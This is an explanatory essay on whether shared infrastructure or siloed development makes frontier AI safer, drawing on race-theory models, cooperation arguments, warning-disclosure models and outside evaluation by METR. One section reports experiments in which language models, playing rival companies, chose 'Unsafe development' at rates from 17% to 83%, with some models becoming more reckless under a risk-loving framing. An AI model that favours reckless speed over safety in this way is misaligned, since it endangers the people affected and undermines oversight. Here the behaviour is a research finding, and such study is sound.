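# Shared infrastructure or separate development: which makes advanced technology safer

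## What developers can share, and how sharing can change risk

Companies that build the same dangerous technology can work separately or partly together. In siloed development, each developer keeps its methods, findings, failures and tests to itself. Shared infrastructure means tools, components, facilities, databases or institutions that several developers use and none fully owns. Most industries mix the two. Airlines compete for passengers but rely on the same air traffic control, and banks compete for deposits but let each other's customers use their cash machines.

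How much developers share matters for safety because an accident often hurts people who had no dealings with the firm that caused it, and because rival firms are often about to make the same mistake. Railways, airlines, chemical companies and nuclear operators all had to decide how much to share, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are deciding now.

### "Open or closed" is several choices

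An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot has several parts, and its developer can publish any of them without the others, though public argument about AI tends to treat openness as all or nothing. The parts are the program code, the training data, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) sorts models by what their makers released. The research institute Ai2 published everything needed to rebuild its OLMo models, including the training data. Meta's LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek's R1 came with weights and the code to run them, but without the training data. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, but nobody outside the companies that made them can reproduce them from scratch. The Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme that *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026)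 describes, divides a release into 17 components, including the test data and the usage documentation.

Developers can decide whether to share safety information separately from whether to release a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models at the time but published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. A company could also do the opposite, publishing its safety tests while keeping its weights private.

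A developer can also choose whether to share with the public, a closed group of rivals, or a regulator. It can reverse some of these choices later, for example by leaving a sharing group or no longer admitting visitors to a laboratory, but it cannot recall model weights it has released. Özcan and colleagues stress that copies of a released model circulate indefinitely, and that users can cheaply remove its built-in safeguards with a little more training.

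| What passes between developers | Who usually receives it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and threat reports | A closed group of rivals, for warnings and near misses; a regulator, for serious accidents | Shopkeepers on one street warn each other about forged banknotes |
| Safety methods and tests | The public, or a closed group if publication would spoil the test | Competing carmakers run the same published crash test |
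| Standards and rules | The public; a regulator may enforce them | One maker's USB cable charges another maker's phone |
| Components | Anyone who buys or downloads them | Competing cars contain brakes from one supplier |
| Facilities | A closed group that splits the cost, or a regulator's testers | Several small bakeries rent one commercial kitchen |
| Capability findings and model weights | The public, if the developer publishes; otherwise chosen partners or a regulator's testers | A restaurant prints the recipe for its best-selling dish |

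The USB specification is an open standard, a published document that anyone may read, criticise and implement. It produces interoperability, meaning that separately built devices work together without special arrangement. A capability finding is knowledge that makes a system more powerful rather than safer.

### Why developers share too little

Economists call a good non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can be prevented from using it. A public good is both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rivalrous, since anyone can catch them and they can run out. A satellite network is a "club good" because its operator can refuse service, even though one person's use leaves no less for others.

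A safety test doesn't wear out with use, but its developer can keep it secret, so the developer decides what kind of good it is. Developing separately keeps the test private, sharing it within a closed group of rivals makes it a club good, and publishing it makes it a public good.

A hypothetical example shows why developers might not produce the test at all. Suppose four developers are building similar systems that all contain the same hidden fault. If the fault isn't fixed, it will cause $12 million in expected damage per system, with $4 million falling on the developer and $8 million on everyone else. A test that finds the fault costs $6 million to invent and nothing to copy.

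A developer acting alone will not pay for the test, since it would spend 6 million to save itself 4 million. Society would want the test even for a single system, because 6 million would prevent 12 million of damage. The 8 million that falls on outsiders is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that a developer creates but does not consider in its decision.

If the four developers share one test, it prevents 48 million of damage. If they split the bill, each pays 1.5 million, saves 4 million and comes out 2.5 million ahead. But a developer that refuses to pay, and waits for the other three to finish the test and publish it, comes out 4 million ahead. Using a common good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding, and if all four developers try it, nobody builds the test.

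An agreement to split the cost of the test would end free riding among the four developers, but it would not by itself make them count the harm to outsiders. If the cost rose to 20 million, each would pay 5 million to save 4 million, so all four would decline, even though the test would still prevent 48 million of damage. For developers to count the harm to outsiders, liability law, regulation or the loss of customers has to make them pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this externality with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake defect. A failed brake endangers pedestrians, who never had the chance to choose a safer car.

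The example also assumes that the test teaches its users only about safety. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. They think tools that detect harmful output, procedures for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms can be cleanly separated from capability. Other safety work cannot, including research on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and anything that makes a model more reliable, since a more reliable model is also more useful. They put testing in both categories, because a protocol for checking a safety property can be shared freely, while an evaluation that needs sophisticated AI reasoning to run may give recipients some of that sophistication.

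They also worry that if everyone expects companies to give their safety advances away, companies will have less reason to pay for them. In the example, requiring companies to publish without requiring them to contribute means the inventor still spends 6 million to save 4 million.

### How sharing acts on risk

Sharing can change the danger from a technology in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

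- It alters the incentive to hurry, because what a developer gains by cutting corners depends on what its rivals have and on what it knows about them.
- It spreads lessons, so that one firm's accident can prevent another's.
- It exposes faults, since outsiders may notice what the designers missed.
- It ties systems to common weaknesses, and a flaw in a part that everybody uses can cause a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together.
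- It passes power to people who may misuse it.

The size of each effect depends on what is shared. A report of a near miss teaches other developers about a hazard and usually gives them little new capability. A flaw in a widely used component can make many systems fail at once, even if everyone who uses it means well. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for faults, but it also gives the model's full capability to anyone with enough computing power to run it.

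### Frontier AI in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. There are only a few, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead. They sell access to their best public models but keep the weights private, and they have stronger models that they have not released. Open-weight models are some months behind.

The most powerful systems are developed almost in silos, while slightly older capabilities are available to everybody. The rivals do share some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement among six companies, including the three leaders, to exchange warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also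 hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Outside auditors may soon see more than rivals do, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### An early case for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, made the case for this sort of arrangement in 2019. They first argue that customers, courts and regulators, which normally push companies to spend on safety, are all weak forces in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers have trouble measuring it too, and regulators know less than developers do. Much of the harm would fall on third parties.

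In a technology race, companies benefit from arriving first, and caution slows them down. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if none had made cuts, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they have not raced to the bottom in this way. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made them bear more of the cost of failure.

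"Cooperating" here has a narrow meaning. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, and it may go on competing as hard as it likes over everything else. Take two developers, and let *p* be the probability that the first assigns to the second being careful. Write *a* for the first developer's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful and its rival rushes, *c* if it rushes while its rival is careful, and *d* if both rush. Care is the rational choice when

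*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, for example, rushing yields 2 more whatever the rival does, so even complete trust in the rival doesn't make care the better choice. If customers begin to shun whichever firm is more reckless, lowering *c* to 9, care becomes the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. If the payoff for being the only careful firm also rises, with *b* going from 2 to 3, the threshold falls to one half.

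The paper's five conditions for cooperation correspond to the five variables in that inequality. Developers need high trust (*p*), a large shared gain from mutual care (*a*), low exposure to a rival's recklessness (*b*), little advantage from exploiting a careful rival (*c*) and a bad outcome for everyone if all are reckless (*d*). A companion summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives everyday examples. A firm that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its plugs will not fit most devices. Electronics makers that switched to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union had little to fear from a competitor that kept using lead, because the rules shut that competitor out of the market.

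Four strategies follow from the conditions:

- **Correct mistaken beliefs**, above all the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.
- **Do joint research** on problems whose solutions many firms could use, such as safety datasets, common benchmarks and methods for formally verifying what a system will do.
- **Open more of development to oversight**, by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people who find bugs.
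- **Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones**, through public praise and criticism, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

The authors argue for selective sharing. "Full openness is rarely called for", they write, and they want developers to be wary of releasing private data or systems that are easy to misuse. They prefer openness that grows in steps, with each side revealing a little more as the other does, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

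The argument is theoretical and assumes that arriving first in AI brings at least a moderate advantage, which the paper acknowledges may be false. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better. The paper also acknowledges that sorting firms into careful and reckless is crude, because real companies invest in safety to varying degrees and may disagree about whether a promise has been broken. The hardest problem may concern trust, which grows when developers can see how their rivals work. But the paper also expects the race to be worse when the leaders are close together, and a company that lets rivals see its work to prove it is careful may also reveal how close they are.

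## Whether seeing a rival's progress makes developers more careful or less

Developers can learn how far a rival has got, without learning its methods, from benchmark scores, product launches, leaks and outside testers' reports. This knowledge can change how carefully they work. A company that learns it is far ahead has time for another round of safety tests, while one that learns a rival is just behind may skip them.

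Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of races between developers, and the models differ on whether openness makes a race safer. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and whether developers can still react to one another after the race has begun.

### If the best performer always wins

The oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives the most pessimistic answer. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The outcome for everyone depends on the winner's safety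 level, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing its place. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times what the runner-up gets from that. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

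*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, so its safety is the gap divided by the enmity, with a ceiling of 1.

When *e* = 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried to be completely safe, the runner-up would have a reason to overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.9, because overtaking would be worth about 0.9 to the runner-up and staying behind would be worth 0.5. If the gap is 0.4 instead, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. When the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

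Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams gamble, while strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, so a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak. When teams can see each other's capabilities, a reckless team can win whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. As skill becomes more important relative to risk-taking (as μ grows), the danger shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ for *n* teams that know only their own capability, but only in proportion to 1/μ for teams that can see each other's.

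Development is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. If a team then gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), again capped at 1.

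With two teams, the formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, skill matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception to the result they are usually remembered for, that more information is more dangerous. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information is safer than private information, as the bottom row shows. They suggest encouraging teams to share more in that situation and to keep their knowledge secret in the opposite one, but they add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

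The column of zeros has little practical use in 2026. According to the paper, AI researchers in 2013 came close to not knowing their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution. Companies that test their systems against the same public benchmarks know much more about their capability, so they are choosing between the other two columns.

### If luck can decide the race

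In the 2013 model a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, with two states instead of *n* teams, but let the weaker performer win sometimes. If the two states' performances (capability minus safety) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

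The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% of the time if *m* is 6, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. The 2013 model corresponds to an infinite *m*.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Others discover that they are close together and cut their precautions to get ahead. When decisiveness is high, the harm from close rivals outweighs the calming effect on distant ones, as in 2013. When decisiveness is lower, the calming effect is larger, and it is safer for each state to see the other's capability than to know only its own. In the plotted simulation, with enmity of 0.9, the ranking flips at *m* = 6.

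The 2013 result depends on the assumption that a small lead guarantees victory, and relaxing that assumption far enough reverses the result. A working-paper version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says the earlier finding "only holds under high decisiveness".

When two states are exactly level, a small sacrifice of safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the sacrifice. A lower *m* means luck matters more, and halving *m* halves the temptation to sacrifice safety, so close rivals who can see each other quickly become more careful as luck grows in importance. Rivals who can't see each other adjust more slowly, because much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks in the hope of catching up. Whatever the value of *m*, states that know nobody's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know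 only their own.

Whether this is good news for AI depends on how decisive the AI race is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. They expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when developers still have to search many ideas for one that works. They illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take. They spent heavily to move faster, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

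Frontier AI looks fairly decisive by that standard, since each new system builds on the last by methods that developers understand well. But it isn't clear what would count as winning, because a company that leads for three months and then falls behind has not won in the sense that either model requires.

The authors also fit four historical races into their scheme:

- **Missiles in the 1950s.** The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, against 40 of their own. By 1965 they had built more than 1,000.
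- **Satellites.** The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and launched its own satellite four months later.
- **South Africa's nuclear weapons.** South Africa built six in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it.
- **The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build weapons, can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try.

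Sputnik and South Africa fit the claim that close rivals are safer when they can't see each other's progress, and the missile race and the treaty fit the claim that distant rivals are safer when they can. But there is only one case for each combination of closeness and visibility, and the authors picked them as illustrations. South Africa may have had no rival near enough to race against. The missile race is the most telling of the four. The authors treat it as a state gambling because it believed it was far behind. If the Americans had been able to count Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, they would have seen there was no large arsenal to catch up with.

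### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies can respond to what a rival does next. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. A company that slows down only if its rivals do needs to know whether they are still holding back.

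Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without a government making them. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can strike at any moment while the more advanced company is above the threshold, but not otherwise. "Pacing" means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

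A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A racing company gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both companies race, each extra unit of capability raises profit by only α − β. When the hazard is lower than (1 − *g*) × (α − β), this gain still outweighs the danger, and neither will keep a promise to slow down. But if the rival will race regardless, a company that slows down gives up the full α on every unit, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing therefore remains a sensible response to a racing rival until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*) × α.

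With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard in the table is the paper's "effective hazard", a single number that summarises the danger along the whole racing path.

| Effective hazard | If each company sees the other's progress at once | If news of progress arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race | Both race, however short the delay |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both may race or both may pace | Pacing can last only if the delay is short |
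| Above 1 | Pacing can last, and racing come what may is no longer stable | Pacing can last at any delay |

Transparency matters most in the middle row, where both companies would be better off pacing but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of its current profit, against 0.345 from racing on. Each company can keep the other pacing by holding back as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if it breaks away.

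The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress, as it can when its best models run only inside the company. Suppose rivals see a model only when it goes on sale, after a delay *L*. A company that secretly races gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before anybody reacts, and by then the rival can't win it back. Take a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, with the other numbers as before. Pacing is then worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, and its value climbs towards 0.42 as the delay grows. The two are equal at a delay of about 0.61 units of time, and beyond that restraint collapses. (The unit is arbitrary, so this can't be converted into months.)

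Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research from within. This conclusion depends on the hazard being in the middle range and on the companies agreeing about its level, which nobody knows. "Hazard" here means danger to the companies' own profits, so an enormous risk that fell mostly on outsiders could still count as low.

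An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also considers slow news, but in a setting where the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development ends, and where a company that has stopped can't start again. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

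If the news takes time to arrive, the company that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop. In the paper's numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2, yet racing forever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time on average. Delay alone does not look like the main problem, because a disaster in the same example arrives after one unit of racing on average, so news would have to take more than fifteen times as long as the disaster.

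Outcomes are worse when each company thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, a company will stop first and count on a sensible rival to follow. In between, faster news can do harm. With the same numbers, and an 8% chance that the rival is sensible, the two companies can still stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. When the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither stops, because each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. In this example, the harmful range disappears once a company gives its rival more than about a 12% chance of being sensible, so faster news may be a problem only between rivals who trust each other very little.

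The rivals in these two papers learn something different from the rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong the others are, so they can judge whether cutting corners would be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether the other is still holding back, so each can hold back in return. Benchmark scores mostly show how strong a company is. An inspector could instead report that a company has paused a training run, which would show rivals how it is behaving, perhaps without disclosing how good its best model is.

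### How people and language models behave when they can see the score

All of this assumes that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies in a simple race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn along the way.

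A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything at the end, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen Unsafe less often. Participants could see their rival's last move and position throughout.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict how they played. The findings in the title come from an analysis the researchers devised afterwards, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

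In that analysis, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Position mattered less consistently. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind was associated with odds about a third higher, but this result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and lost it when the researchers excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. These results are too weak to establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, and they come closer to showing that people copy a rival's recklessness.

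A bigger limitation for the question of transparency is that every participant could see the rival's progress, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have been more careful if they couldn't see it. The experiment does suggest that visible recklessness spreads, and that visible caution might too, as Fudenberg and Koh's companies would need it to. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh harm to others.

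Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Seven AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in progress best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

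Falling behind had no uniform effect on the models either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last. But when the researchers' instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it was in front and 50% when it was last.

The researchers also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They ran this full check only on that model, so it is weak evidence of how well stronger models understood the game. Still, a model that misreads who is ahead can't be responding meaningfully to its position. For now, these results are better evidence about the models than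 about how companies would behave.

### Warnings that also advertise progress

A company that finds a danger in its own system faces an awkward choice, because a warning may also reveal to rivals how far the company has got. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. The announcement warned people, but it also revealed that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

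*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps outsiders protect themselves and gives a rival a reason to be careful. But it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, since advanced projects find dangerous results more often, and that gives the rival a reason to speed up and catch up. If the warning is strong enough evidence of progress, the rival accelerates at least some of the time.

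A more advanced laboratory loses more when a rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. Because the rival knows this, it infers less progress from a published warning than from a leaked one. The two settle into a balance in which the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others.

Paying laboratories to report can upset this balance without being noticed. Suppose that 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 40% likely to be advanced. The rival's acceleration costs an advanced laboratory 2 and a less advanced one 1, and the cost of preparing a report is spread evenly between 0 and 5. If a report brings a benefit of 1.4, advanced laboratories report 8% of their dangerous findings, less advanced ones report 18%, and the rival accelerates after half of the warnings. If a subsidy doubles the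 benefit to 2.8, both reporting rates double, but the rival now accelerates after every warning. The share of dangerous findings that end in acceleration rises from 6% to 24%. Yet 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories both before and after the subsidy, so an official who studied only the published reports would see more of them but no sign that the rival was accelerating more often.

Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk, even though they provoke rivals, if a laboratory's only reason to report is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. A laboratory with that motive would not issue a warning that raised the overall risk. Subsidies remove that guarantee because a laboratory may then report for the money. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can also make each public warning less likely to provoke a rival.

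The model depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If the leading laboratory were out of reach, news of its progress would discourage the rival, much as it does between distant rivals in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. There is little evidence that real companies react this way. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A clearer example of a company reacting to news of progress, though unrelated to safety, is OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

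Outside evaluators might offer a way around the difficulty, because they can report how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. METR examined one leading company's pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

An evaluator may have to rely on evidence that rivals never see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which drew heavily on unpublished material, including the company's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used its models. The report summarised the results, and Anthropic had shown METR some of the underlying evidence during other work. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

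A rival that reads such a review can't check the non-public evidence, so what it learns depends on how much it trusts the evaluator. METR tries to mark where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its word.

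## What happens to a race when developers pool findings or merge projects

When developers pool their work, they can skip some research that they would still have to do if they could only see each other's benchmark scores. They can publish their capability findings, a leader can give older findings to a trailing developer in return for a promise, or they can combine their staff and computers in one project. Each of these changes what a developer gains by finishing first, and therefore how much risk it will take to do so.

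### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how long three competing developers would wait for safety research to catch up. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

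Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower developer also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. When the total risk is small, a *V* of 1% means roughly one percentage point less chance of catastrophe.

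A developer waits another month only if *V* exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much waiting reduces its expected payoff. Developers are impatient, so a payoff that comes a month later is worth 0.25% less to them. Waiting also lowers a developer's chance of winning commercial leadership, which only one developer can win and which makes up half of everything they stand to gain. Arriving early improves the odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. A month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5% through worse odds, for a total loss of about 2.75%.

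On the other side is the safety that a developer gets for its patience. A catastrophe at any of the three ruins the prospects of all of them, and each developer's research accounts for a third of the danger. If one developer waits alone, the danger therefore falls by only a third of *V*. It will wait only if that third is worth at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must reach 8.25% (Gan rounds this to 8.3%). With *N* developers, the hurdle is

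*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075 here), and π is the prize's share of the total stakes (0.5).

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. Nobody's odds get worse and the danger falls by the full amount *V*, so waiting is worthwhile if *V* exceeds *r*, or 0.25%. If *V* were 6%, all three would gain from delaying together for a month, but none would delay alone.

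| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but a lottery decides the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
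| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06%, under the model's assumption that installed computing power doubles every six months. By month 69 the total has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than a developer's entire stock at the start.

These numbers describe an assumed scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 8.3% is therefore the competitive pressure that would explain a race at that speed in the model, and nobody has measured it. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If safety knowledge didn't build up over time, even a common rule wouldn't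 slow anyone, because delay would only lengthen the exposure.

The common rule is also the best rule for the developers, but it may not be the best for everyone else. It doesn't account for how customers benefit from better AI or what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe.

A developer can't do much by itself. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%.

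### If developers publish every finding at once

In the model, if all three developers publish their capability findings immediately, they work from the same knowledge and slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though no rule limits their speed. Gan calls this immediate sharing the ideal form of open source.

When developers pool their findings, the contest for the prize is the first thing to disappear. Each discovery moves all of them forward together, so nobody can get ahead, and with three developers, each wins the prize a third of the time.

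The hazard externality also disappears. When a developer works alone, enough extra research to bring its arrival forward by a month adds a third of *V* to the danger that all three developers face. Once they share their findings, the same research adds the same danger but brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third of a month. Each month the developer gains therefore adds the full *V* to the danger, just as it does for the industry under a common rule, and the developer stops adding research where *V* equals 0.25%.

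Publication slows the race by making capability research a worse investment. Blomquist and colleagues feared this effect on safety work, but Gan wants it for capability findings in a race. A result this strong requires both parts of the effect. In the model, removing only the contest leaves a 12% risk, and removing only the externality leaves 33%.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

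- **They come late.** A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and part of the contest returns.
- **They are incomplete.** Research that a developer keeps to itself gives it a private reason to speed up again.
- **They cross borders.** Foreign rivals can read published findings too, and the model contains no foreign rivals.

All three apply in 2026. Open-weight models trail the leading developers' private models by some months, and releasing weights without the methods behind them shares less than the full publication Gan has in mind. Full publication would also need enforcement, because a developer that secretly withheld its best finding would regain the advantage the others had given up. The model covers only accidents and loss of control, not misuse of the published findings.

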